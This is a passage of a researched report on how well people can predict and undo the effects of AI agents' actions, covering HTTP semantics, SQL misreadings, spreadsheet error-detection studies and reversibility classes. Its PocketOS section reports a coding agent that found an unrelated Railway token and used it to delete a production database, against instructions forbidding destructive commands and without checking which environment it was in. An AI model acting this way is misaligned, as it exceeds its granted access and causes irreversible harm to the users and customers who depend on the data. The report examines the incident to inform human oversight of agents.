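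Sometimes customers cannot choose a narrower credential. Prisma, a database company, gives customers a connection string that includes a password. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) explains that nobody can make this credential read-only or limit it to certain tables. Datta was writing after intruders may have reached passwords and keys that customers had stored with Railway, but the same limitation affects agents. An agent that needs only to count last month's orders would hold a credential that lets it change every record.

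### "Safe" and "idempotent" requests

The web has a standard vocabulary for the effects of requests, but it covers less than its terms suggest. Most API requests use HTTP, the protocol that also delivers web pages. The current version of the standard is RFC 9110, *HTTP Semantics* (RFC Editor, 2022). Every HTTP request begins with a method, such as GET to fetch something, POST to submit something or DELETE to remove something.

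In the standard, a method is safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the sender neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET is safe, but POST and DELETE are not. A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. If a connection fails and a program doesn't know whether its request arrived, it can resend an idempotent request without doing the job twice.

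DELETE is idempotent, which means that repeating a request has no effect beyond that of the first. Idempotence does not limit the damage the first request can do, such as destroying a company's records by deleting the volume that stores them.

"Safe" is closer to what a user wants to know, but it describes what the sender asks for, not every effect of the request. A server may still record a safe request, and opening an advertisement can cost the advertiser money. The definition also doesn't cover disclosure, so a GET request for a confidential customer list counts as safe. Finally, service designers have to follow the standard, and a badly designed service could still delete something in response to a GET.

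Many services don't use HTTP methods to separate reading data from changing it. Railway's API uses GraphQL, where programs commonly send every request to the same address with the method POST. A request to list volumes and a request to delete one then differ only in the text of the message. RFC Editor's *RFC 10008 on The HTTP QUERY Method* (2026) introduced a method called QUERY, which can send a longer question and marks the request as safe and idempotent. Services that adopt it could make read-only requests easier to recognise, though the user would still have to work out what information the request reveals.

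### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), an AI agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, and the hosting company, Railway, have both published accounts of the deletion.

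According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with a credential and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It found a Railway token in a file that had nothing to do with the task, and used the token to send a request whose central part was this:

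`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

In GraphQL, a mutation is a request that changes something. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Neither account mentions an approval prompt that showed Crane the request before it ran. If there had been one, a careful reader would have learned from "volumeDelete" that the request would delete a volume. That could have been reason enough to refuse, since the task did not call for deleting anything. But a user who believed that the agent was deleting a disposable test volume would have needed several facts that the request did not contain.

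The request identified the volume by a code that did not show whether the volume held test or live data. Someone could have looked this up, since Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes a separate request for details of a volume in a particular environment. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis and so isn't wholly reliable. A model produces such an explanation after the event, and the explanation may not describe what led to the action.

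The token's permissions were also not visible. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it had "blanket authority" over Railway's API, as PC Gamer quotes him. He complained that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. In the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes this, saying that Railway already had tokens limited to one workspace or one project and that Crane's token had the broadest access available. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

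Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where an agent can act, but he doesn't mention one that allows domain changes and forbids deletions. A project token might have confined the agent to one project and still let it delete the volume there.

The API request also didn't show when the deletion would take effect. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the website for managing an account, had 48 hours to change their mind, but the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Although Railway's API documentation described the deletion as permanent, a user who knew only the dashboard could reasonably have expected the grace period. A customer had already run into this difference eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) reports using the same API request to remove one of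 two conflicting volumes and choosing the one with the live data by mistake. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

Crane and Abdelwahab also described the backups differently. Crane wrote that they had been deleted with the volume, as the documentation warned, and that his most recent recoverable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab said that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another location, whether or not customers have set up their own. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still waiting for Railway to say whether it could recover anything. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the restoration was apparently complete.

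The call therefore did not destroy the data permanently, though Crane had good reason to think it had. A user who read the documentation and predicted permanent loss would have been right to refuse the call, even though the prediction turned out wrong. The recovery also could not undo the Saturday the rental firms had spent without their records.

Crane blames Cursor as well as Railway. The project's instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but Crane argues that such instructions are only advice to a model. He wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but puts more weight on delays and ways to undo actions. Tom's Hardware found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

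Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour grace period as dashboard deletions, and it now also delays deleting backups. The text of the request has not changed, so a user who learned in April what volumeDelete did would now be wrong about its effect.

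## How well do people predict what a database query will do?

People misread database queries even though a query shows more of its effect than `make clean` does, since it names the tables it works on and usually specifies which rows it applies to. A query also looks more like English than a shell command does, but its English words follow unfamiliar rules, which is one reason people misread it.

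A table holds records of one kind, such as customers. Each row is one record, and each column holds one detail, such as a name or a city. SQL is the standard language for working with tables. SELECT reads rows, UPDATE changes them and DELETE removes them.

### A deletion that deletes nothing

Suppose a shop has five customers, numbered 1 to 5: Amir, Beth, Carl, Dina and Emil. A second table holds the orders:

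| order_id | customer_id |
|---|---|
| 101 | 1 |
| 102 | 1 |
| 103 | 2 |
| 104 | 3 |
| 105 | (missing) |

Amir, Beth and Carl have orders, Dina and Emil have none, and nobody recorded who placed order 105. The owner asks an agent to delete the customers who have never ordered anything, and the agent proposes this:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders);`

The part in parentheses lists the customer numbers in the orders table. The query deletes nobody, though a reader would expect it to delete Dina and Emil, whose numbers aren't on that list.

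SQL represents a missing value as NULL, so the list is 1, 1, 2, 3 and NULL. To decide whether to delete Dina, who is number 4, the database checks whether 4 differs from every entry. It differs from 1, 2 and 3, but the comparison with NULL is unknown because the missing number might be 4. That makes the whole condition unknown, and DELETE removes only rows for which the condition is true, so Dina's row stays. Emil's row stays for the same reason.

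The query deletes nothing now, but it could if the data changes. If someone fills in Dina's number for order 105, the same query will delete Emil. If someone removes order 105, it will delete both Dina and Emil. A user who ran the query once, saw no effect and concluded that it was harmless would be wrong.

The usual correction leaves missing values off the list:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders WHERE customer_id IS NOT NULL);`

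This deletes Dina and Emil, but it may delete other records too. Suppose a third table holds messages from customers, four from Dina and two from Emil. The database's designer can choose what happens to messages when their customer is deleted. The database can block the deletion, keep the messages without a customer number, or delete them too. The last option is called a cascading delete, and the designer sets it by writing ON DELETE CASCADE in the definition of the messages table.

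With that rule in place, the corrected query deletes two customers and six messages, although it contains no reference to messages. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, would then report "DELETE 2", which counts only the customers. If the messages had attachments in a fourth table with the same rule, those would be deleted too.

### Conditions and joins

A query can also go wrong because its condition is missing or too broad. `DELETE FROM customers;` is a valid query that removes every customer.

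A condition that is too broad is harder to notice. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, asked people to count the authors named Adam in a database of books. Four of the ten participants who worked with AI-written queries submitted one that searched for `%Adam%`, where each percent sign stands for any text. The query also matched surnames, such as that of Douglas Adams, and returned 39 authors instead of 21. A DELETE with the same condition would have removed 18 authors too many.

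Joins cause a different problem. A join combines rows from two tables, for instance to show each customer's name beside their orders. It produces one row for each match, so Amir, who has two orders, appears twice, and an agent that emailed everyone in the result might email him twice. If the query omits the condition that links orders to customers, the database pairs each of the five customers with each of the five orders and returns 25 rows. *Qr-Hint* (2024) analysed faulty queries written by students and found that students often left out such conditions when a query involved many tables.

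### Reading SQL

Several experiments have tested whether people can tell what a query means. In *QueryVis*, Leventidis, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2020) showed nine queries to 42 SQL users as text, a diagram or both. For each query, participants chose its meaning from four similar descriptions. One question required them to distinguish artists who have no album containing a certain kind of track from artists who have at least one album containing no such track.

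Participants were 20% faster with diagrams than with text. They also made 21% fewer errors, but the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.15). The results describe a selected group, because people had to answer four of six SQL questions correctly to take part, and only 114 of the 710 who tried did so. Some of the others may have been guessing for the pay, so the pass rate isn't a fair measure of SQL users in general.

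A later experiment gives a clearer idea of how often people misread the text. In *On The Reasonable Effectiveness of Relational Diagrams* (Gatterbauer and Dunne, 2024), 50 people had to recognise whether a query found sailors who had reserved some boat, no boat, not all boats or all boats. SQL has no direct way to say "all", so the query for all boats has to look for sailors for whom there is no boat they have not reserved.

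Participants were 21 percentage points more accurate with diagrams than with SQL text. Since accuracy with diagrams can't exceed 100%, average accuracy with the text was at most 79%. The researchers excluded anyone who answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so average accuracy with the text would likely have been lower if everyone had been counted.

Other researchers have looked for the false beliefs behind such errors. Miedema, Aivaloglou and Fletcher (2021) asked 21 students to think aloud while they wrote queries. Miedema, Liut and colleagues (2024), in *There is no ambiguity on what to return*, then tested 12 of the misconceptions from that study on 249 students at six universities. One misconception was tested with a flawed question. Each of the other 11 appeared in between 1% and 28% of answers. The most common of these was the belief that `IS` or `==` can replace `=`.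 That belief matters little when a user is approving an agent's query, because the agent writes the query and the database would normally reject one that broke its rules.

One of their questions was closer to an approver's task, because it asked students whether a given query was correct. The query was supposed to find the customers with a shopping list for the earliest day in January 2022 that had any lists, but it compared a single date with the result of an inner query that could return every date in January. Only 97 of the 249 students gave the intended answer, that the query would cause an error, and 38 thought it was correct.

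The intended answer is itself debatable, because many databases raise the error only if the table contains several January dates, and SQLite, a small database built into many apps, uses the first date. The students had to predict what the query would do without knowing the data or which database would run it, and users of agents may be in the same position.

### Checking queries that a model wrote

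A user who reviews an agent's query has one advantage over a student with an exam question, because they know what they wanted. *Learning SQL from within* (2024) distinguishes errors that a reader can find in the query itself from logical errors, which only someone who knows the task can recognise. Logical errors are among those that students most often fail to correct after several attempts.

Users may need to know the database as well as the task. *PV-SQL* (2026) classified the failures of six language models on a set of realistic database questions. About a third came from putting the query together wrongly, and much of the rest came from misunderstanding the question or the database. For example, a model might pick the wrong one of two columns with similar names, and the query would still look sensible to an SQL expert who had never seen the data.

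*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2023 paper, describes a study in which 26 people tried to repair faulty queries written by three models that are now several generations old. Nine were novices, ten had intermediate skills and seven were experienced. Participants succeeded in 56% of attempts overall, but in only 30% of attempts on hard queries. Step-by-step explanations, diagrams and a chatbot made no significant difference to accuracy.

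Expertise did affect how people worked. When step-by-step explanations were available, novices used them for 86% of queries and experts for 53%. One expert found them redundant because most errors were visible at first glance. But every query in the experiment was wrong, and participants knew they had to fix it, so the study didn't measure how often people notice an error in a query they expect to be right.

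Ipeirotis and Zheng came closer to that situation. They gave 12 tasks to 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten wrote their own queries. The other ten described what they wanted to GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken, and could read, edit and run the query it produced. The GPT-4o group took 31% less time per query but got only 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own.

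With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). One participant's system also timed out on 11 of the 12 tasks, and without that person the figures are 50% and 64%. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, so the error rate may be out of date.

Of the 65 wrong answers in the AI group, 34 came from queries that ran without an error message and returned a plausible result. Participants' positive remarks while working did not reliably predict whether their answers were right. Haste does not seem to explain the errors, since wrong answers took longer on average than correct ones (456 seconds against 374).

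All of these participants could read SQL, and the tasks included hints about which columns to use. Ipeirotis and Zheng make no claim about people who can't read SQL. They describe an earlier 30-person experiment on SQLucid, a tool that links each part of a query to a plain-language explanation. People completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 56% and 67% with two older tools, and the gap between novices and experts narrowed.

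### Judging results instead of code

The most encouraging result comes from people who never saw a query at all. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, recruited 11 university students who had no experience of SQL and weren't studying computer science. The students' answers were used to pick the right query for each of 240 questions, in four steps:

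1. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, proposes several queries that might answer the question.
2. Software searches for a very small database on which these queries give different results.
3. The student reads the question, looks at the small database and chooses the correct result.
4. The software raises the probability of the queries that produce this result, and may then ask about another small database.

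One question asked for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, then returned the names that appeared on both lists. If Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither of them has both. The query looks right even to many experts, but anyone who looks at a table with these two people can see that the answer is wrong.

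The last step allows for mistakes. The software initially assumed that people know the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random. With three options, a student would then choose the correct query's result with probability 0.8 and each wrong result with probability 0.1. Suppose the software gives query A a probability of 60% and query B 40%, and the student chooses B's result. The probability of B rises to (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 84%.

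The students chose the right result 72% of the time. The software combined their answers and selected a correct query for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice. The database experts who had written the original queries for these questions also scored 75%. The experts' mistakes included mishandling missing values and using a join that dropped singers who had given no concerts. Two of the researchers had used the same tool to set the correct answers, which may have favoured the method, but the original collection's corresponding author agreed with their corrections.

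Judging results was easier partly because the students didn't need to know SQL. The software had also done the hardest part, finding a case where the faulty query fails. Someone who reads the pet query has to realize without help that two people could be called Alice. The examples averaged only about eight records, so the students could work out the right answer themselves.

Ordinary query results have neither advantage. The participants who searched for `%Adam%` could see their result, but 39 is a believable number of authors. A table of three people that included Abigail Adams would have made the mistake obvious.

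### Queries that change data

Zhong and colleagues tested only queries that read data, and no published study appears to have repeated the experiment with deletions or updates. Part of the method should work for those too. Software could show the shop's owner a small set of customers and orders before and after the proposed deletion. If the set included an order without a customer, the owner would see that Dina and Emil were still there and that the first query had failed.

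Cascading deletes would be harder to catch. To keep its examples simple, the software removes every table that none of the proposed queries mentions. That would include the messages table, so the owner would see two customers disappear but not the six messages. Even if the table stayed, the software would not seek out examples that show the lost messages, because it looks for cases in which the proposed queries differ, and every query that deletes Dina would also delete her messages.

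A small example also can't show how much real data a query will affect. The owner might correctly approve the rule "delete customers without orders" without knowing that a failed import had left 20,000 regular customers with no orders on record. The owner would need to see how many rows the query would affect in every table, which a trial run on a copy of the real database could show. They could then see that 20,000 was too many, but they couldn't check a list that long for a few customers who shouldn't be deleted.

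## How well do spreadsheet users catch errors in formulas?

A shop owner who can't read SQL may well keep the accounts in a spreadsheet, which is also a program. Each cell holds a value or a formula, but a cell with a formula normally shows only the result. *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) treats writing formulas as programming, and notes that people use formulas to manage retirement funds, calculate taxes and run payrolls. Few of these people have any training in programming, but they are responsible for the results. Spreadsheets are the best-studied precedent for users who have to vouch for computations they can't easily inspect.

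Suppose the owner's costs for the month are in cells B2 to B6: 400, 250, 300, 150 and 900. The total comes from this formula, in which the colon marks a range of cells:

`=SUM(B2:B5)`

The sheet shows 1,100, but the costs add up to 2,000. The formula stops one row too early, perhaps because somebody added the last cost later. To find the mistake, the owner would have to open the cell, read the range and compare it with the rows above. Because 1,100 is believable, the total itself gives the owner no reason to check.

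### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers have measured how often people catch formula errors by planting some in spreadsheets and asking people to find them. In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993), 30 certified public accountants and 30 business students checked six small spreadsheets. Each contained up to two errors, which the researchers considered simple and conspicuous. On average, participants found only about 55% of the errors.

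The accountants were better at finding accounting errors, such as a misunderstanding of depreciation. People with more spreadsheet experience worked faster than novices but found no more of the formula errors, such as a reference to the wrong cell.

A later experiment contradicts that last result. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) planted 42 errors in a workbook and asked 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students to correct them. The professionals corrected 72% of all errors and 79% of the formula errors, compared with 58% and 63% for the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the earlier study missed the effect of experience because its participants had rated their own expertise. However, their own study had only 13 professionals, who worked from emailed copies with no time limit, while the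 students had a single class period. Experience probably does help people correct formulas, but these professionals still left about a fifth of the formula errors uncorrected.

Bishop and McDaid also recorded which cells each person selected and for how long. The number of cells a person inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected, so many errors may have survived because nobody looked at them. Looking was not always enough, however. One formula was supposed to warn when spending went over a limit:

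`=IF(F10+F18>7000,"Exceeds Limit","Within Limit")`

The limit in the formula should have been 70,000, the figure given in a note on the spreadsheet. Nearly all the professionals opened this cell exactly twice, but only 38% of them corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid think the professionals may have understood the logic so easily that they did not check the number. An experienced developer could similarly miss a wrong folder name in a familiar command.

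Displaying the formulas does not necessarily help people find errors. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), 113 business students looked for eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet. Four groups saw it on paper or on a screen, with or without the formulas, and a fifth had a printout with each formula in small type under its result. The students found about half the errors overall. Those who could refer to the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers. Those with paper copies found more errors than those with screens, but took longer. Most approval prompts display the command on the assumption that people will use it, which this experiment gives some reason to doubt.

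### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Panko took steps to keep them from rushing. The students found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups.

The groups did better than individuals only by pooling the errors their members had already found alone. They found no new errors, and one group left out an error that a member had found. If three people each had a 63% chance of finding an error, and their misses were unrelated, there would be about a 95% chance (1 − 0.37³) that at least one of them found it. The groups fell well short of that, mostly because people tended to miss the same errors. A company that asks a second employee to approve an agent's actions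 should therefore expect some improvement, but less than if the two employees' misses were unrelated.

Individuals were also overconfident about what they had found. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) suggests that this is because people are proud of the errors they fix and have no way of knowing how many remain.

Across nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants, Panko reports an average detection rate of 60%, but detection varied widely. In one experiment, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest errors, and fewer than 60% found even the easiest. Omissions are especially hard to detect because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

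These figures may overstate how well users catch errors in everyday use, because the participants knew they were looking for errors, as did those who repaired faulty queries.

### Counting errors in real spreadsheets

Working spreadsheets contain many errors that their owners have missed, but the often-quoted error rates depend heavily on what the auditors counted. Panko combines inspections of 85 working spreadsheets, mostly by commercial auditing firms, and reports errors in 94%.

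*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) examined an earlier version of this estimate, which also put the share of faulty cells at 5.2%. Most of the studies behind it gave little or no definition of an error. The 5.2% came largely from 30 financial models in which auditors raised "issues" with 6.9% of the distinct formulas. An issue was something to discuss with the developer, not necessarily a mistake. The models were also early versions, which their developers later revised six times on average.

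A spreadsheet audit can raise many more issues than there are errors. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) describes an audit of 25 spreadsheets from five organisations in which 381 issues were reduced to 177 agreed errors. One organisation's five spreadsheets had no errors.

Hard-coding causes further disagreement. A formula such as `=B7*0.2` contains the tax rate itself instead of taking it from a separate cell, so the result is right today but will be wrong when the rate changes. According to Panko, an audit by Powell's team found errors in 0.9% of cells when hard-coding was left out, but the team spent only about three hours on each spreadsheet and so may have missed some. Powell and colleagues conclude that nobody can give managers a reliable overall error rate, though they also found no study of actual spreadsheets in which errors were rare or inconsequential.

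Even a low error rate per cell can make a final result wrong. If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a total that depends on 100 formulas has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of relying on at least one wrong formula. Real spreadsheets are often larger. Hermans and Murphy-Hill, cited by Panko, counted more than 20 million formula cells in 9,120 spreadsheets that became available through legal proceedings against the energy company Enron, or about 2,200 per spreadsheet. Many of those cells would be copies of the same formula, so there are fewer than 2,200 separate chances of error, but few owners could have read every cell.

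### Aids for people who cannot program

One response has been to help people test their spreadsheets without teaching them to program. Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and their colleagues developed a method called "What You See Is What You Test". Fisher and colleagues demonstrate it on a sheet that works out whether an order of pens and paper clips is within an office's budget:

1. Every cell with a formula starts with a red border, which means that the user has not tested it.
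2. The user looks at the cell that shows whether the order is within budget, decides that the answer is right for the current numbers and ticks it.
3. The border turns partly blue. The formula has one branch for orders within the budget and one for orders over it, and the tick covers only the branch that produced this answer.
4. To turn the border fully blue, the user has to try numbers that bring the other branch into play and judge that answer too.
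5. If the user later changes a formula, the cells it affects become less blue again.

*Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) reports that the method helped people test more thoroughly and find more faults, even when they had no training in testing. It also made their testing faster and less repetitive. However, the border turns blue when a user ticks an answer, even if the answer is wrong.

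The researchers also tried assertions, which are rules about what a cell may contain, such as that a grade must lie between 0 and 100. In an experiment listed in Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*, all participants had the coloured borders, but computer scientists had added assertions to one group's spreadsheets. That group was significantly better at fixing faults. The improvement required someone who knew the right limits to write them down first.

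Simple advice helped students make fewer errors when building spreadsheets in an experiment that Powell and colleagues describe. Students with no guidance averaged 6.4 errors, while those given a short list of tips on planning, testing or simplifying formulas averaged 4.2 to 4.6. Advice on what to look for has had less consistent results. In another study, people given a classification of spreadsheet errors found more risky practices but fewer wrong numbers.

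The testing aids work partly because people can often recognise a wrong answer without understanding the formula that produced it. Students who didn't know SQL could do the same when they judged queries by their output. But the user has to be able to change the numbers and check the new result, which an approval prompt seldom allows.

### Checking formulas that an AI wrote

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. Some compared it with other online sources, which can settle a question of fact but can't confirm a shop's own monthly costs.

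People who check a spreadsheet may also look at the wrong things. In *TEN* (2025), 21 spreadsheet users evaluated and corrected computer-generated tables. In earlier pilot sessions, people often focused on fonts, spacing and the number of formulas.

Some common faults in AI-written analyses can't be seen in the result. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) gives the example of a claim that email brings in about 45% of a website's traffic from people aged 45 to 70. The calculation doesn't filter by age, so the figure covers everybody. This is an error of omission, which people inspecting spreadsheets by hand tend to miss.

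In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested whether following an agent's work as it happens helps users. Their agent, Pista, pauses after each significant change to an Excel sheet, explains the change, and shows the formula and the cells it affects. The user can ask questions or correct that step before Pista continues. Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, did one task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

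With Pista, participants explained what the agent had done more fully, making an average of 4.38 relevant points per explanation, compared with 2.94 with the other version. The number of points is an imperfect measure of comprehension, since a detailed explanation can still be wrong.

The results for the work itself were weaker. Participants met 53% of the task's requirements with Pista and 50% without it. An average of 2.12 problems were found per session with Pista and 1.75 without it, including problems that the tool pointed out. Only six of the 16 participants used the feature that displayed the formulas, and having the formulas had not helped the students in 1996.

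Participants also trusted Pista more, and one said this made thorough checking feel less necessary. Sabouri and colleagues see this trust as earned through participation. But success rates were so similar that the trust could also make people less careful without making their spreadsheets more accurate.

AI may change which errors people have to find. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) expect it to reduce slips such as typing mistakes, but warn that a wrong AI-written formula may be wrong everywhere it is reused. Comparing one row with the next would then not reveal the error, because both rows would contain it.

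### From spreadsheets to approval prompts

The most obvious difference from an approval prompt is time. Bishop and McDaid's professionals spent an average of 28 minutes on their workbook. In Panko's 1999 experiment, students spent about 45 minutes on a sheet with about 20 distinct formulas, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), or more than two minutes per formula. The professionals who corrected the spending limit looked at that formula for about 26 seconds in total. People often spend a few seconds on an approval prompt, and the command in it may be longer than that formula.

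Spreadsheet errors can also usually be corrected later. If the shop's owner notices the missing cost next week, they can fix the total by changing one character, whereas an approved action may take effect at once. But a spreadsheet loses this advantage as soon as somebody acts on it. In 2003, as Thorne and Collins recount, a cut-and-paste mistake at the energy company TransAlta misaligned its bids for power contracts. Anyone who spotted the mistake before the company submitted the bids could have fixed it at no cost, but the bids were binding, so the company could not withdraw them and lost $24 million.

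An approver's job is in some respects easier than correcting a spreadsheet, which requires finding the error and repairing it, because an approver only needs enough doubt to refuse. One formula in Bishop and McDaid's workbook took its value from the wrong cell on another sheet. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, but another 46% noticed a problem and changed the formula incorrectly. Both groups could have refused if they had been responding to an approval prompt. A command to delete a folder may also look more alarming than a formula that ends one row too early.

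A patient reader can usually find in the workbook the facts that determine a formula's result, but a command's effect often depends on state that the approval prompt doesn't show.

Spreadsheets can also cause harm when every formula is correct. Of the 121 publicly reported failures that Thorne and Collins analysed, 12 involved hidden or embedded data, such as hidden rows or a copy of the source data stored in the file. If an agent asks to email `summary.xlsx` to a customer, the user could check every visible number and still approve the email without realising that it also sends the records behind the summary.

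## Can users tell which actions can be undone?

Users can sensibly approve an action they don't fully understand if a mistake would be easy to undo. Most spreadsheet errors, for example, are easy to undo until somebody acts on them. But this works only if users know which of an agent's actions they can undo.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper about agents whose users change their minds partway through a task, sorts actions that change something into three groups. An action is reversible if a second action restores the earlier state exactly. Creating a file is reversible because the file can be deleted. An action is compensable if nothing restores the earlier state but a second action makes up for the change well enough. Booking a ticket is compensable if the traveller can cancel it for a fee. An action is irreversible if no second action makes up for it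 at an acceptable cost, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The idea of compensation comes from 1980s database research on how a system can counteract the finished steps of a long job that fails halfway.

A more capable agent doesn't change these limits. Zhai and colleagues point out that a better planner cannot unsend an email that has already arrived. The groups don't measure how harmful an action is. Permanently losing a thumbnail image may not matter, while a reversible change to a hospital's records could hurt someone before anybody reverses it.

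### Similar actions with different ways back

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, a test of when models ask before acting, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The agent might move a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. On the command line, the second option could look like this:

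`rm preview.png`

The `rm` command normally deletes files without moving them to the Trash. Someone who has only deleted files by dragging them to the Trash has no reason to expect this, and "remove" would accurately describe both actions.

Whether a user can undo sending a message often depends on how soon they try. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), a study of the effects of actions in phone apps, mentions apps that let people retract a message for only about two minutes. Retracting a message within seconds may remove it before the recipient reads it. If the recipient has already read it, retracting it may still remove it from the screen, but the recipient knows what it said.

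Discarding changes to a document depends on what the user has saved, and where. Suppose a user has spent the morning editing notes.txt in a folder that Git looks after, and the agent proposes this:

`git restore notes.txt`

The command replaces the file with the version Git last stored. Saving a file in an editor doesn't add it to Git's history, so if the user saved the morning's work but didn't store it in Git, the work is lost unless the editor or a backup kept a copy. A user who remembers saving could therefore wrongly believe the work is safe and approve the command.

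### Sorting tool calls by how to recover from them

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes software that puts each tool call into one of five classes before it runs. The examples come from its register of tools:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Show the changes waiting to go into Git | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Store a version in Git | Act, then tell the user |
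| R2, compensable | A known further action at limited cost | Create a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Close a browser tab | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Change records with a database query | Never act without explicit permission |

The software classifies a call by looking up the tool in a register of 536 tools from 20 services, not by working out what the call will do. The register gives each tool the class of its broadest effect. Rules can then lower the class for particular inputs, for example when a file-editing tool is only asked for a preview. The software treats a tool it doesn't recognise as R4, unless a trusted service has supplied a description of the tool's effects.

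A company can also have an action treated as R1 if it saves the earlier state first and the save is confirmed before the action runs. This does not work for disclosures.

The classes in the register are drafts, and they are hard to get right. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. His ratings matched the register for 75 tools and were stricter for 67. They disagreed most on the tools that the register called restorable, where a user would most want reassurance, and only one of those 31 kept that label. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change or who would have to reverse it, which shows how much a label can depend on assumptions that a user never sees. The match rate doesn't measure the register's accuracy, because Sufi is one of the designers and had an AI's help.

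### What a claim of restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi argue that the existence of an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. They set five conditions for a claim that an action can be undone:

1. Somebody or something has kept the earlier state.
2. The person or agent who wants to restore it has the authority to do so.
3. Somebody has checked that the method of recovery works.
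4. Recovery protects any work done since the action.
5. The action had no irreversible effects outside the system.

The PocketOS deletion shows that users can't always restore deleted data themselves, even when a copy exists. Railway had a copy, but Crane couldn't access it and had to wait for Railway to restore the data.

Waghmare and Sufi tested the third condition in web browsers by closing a tab that contained a half-written draft and trying to get the text back. The result depended on the browser, the type of text field and whether the page had saved the draft:

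| Draft | Reopen the closed tab in Chromium or Firefox | Reopen the closed tab in Safari | Open the page afresh in any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, not saved | Recovered | Lost | Lost |
| Plain text, saved by the page after every change | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Formatted text, not saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The browsers ran under different conditions, so the results don't prove that Safari itself caused the difference. They do show that a user asked to approve "close tab" would need to know several things that aren't in the request. Someone who had once recovered a draft in Firefox could easily assume, wrongly, that the next one would be recoverable too.

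Git produced a less visible failure. A commit stores a version of a project in Git's history, and the register treated making one as restorable because this command takes it back:

`git reset --soft HEAD~1`

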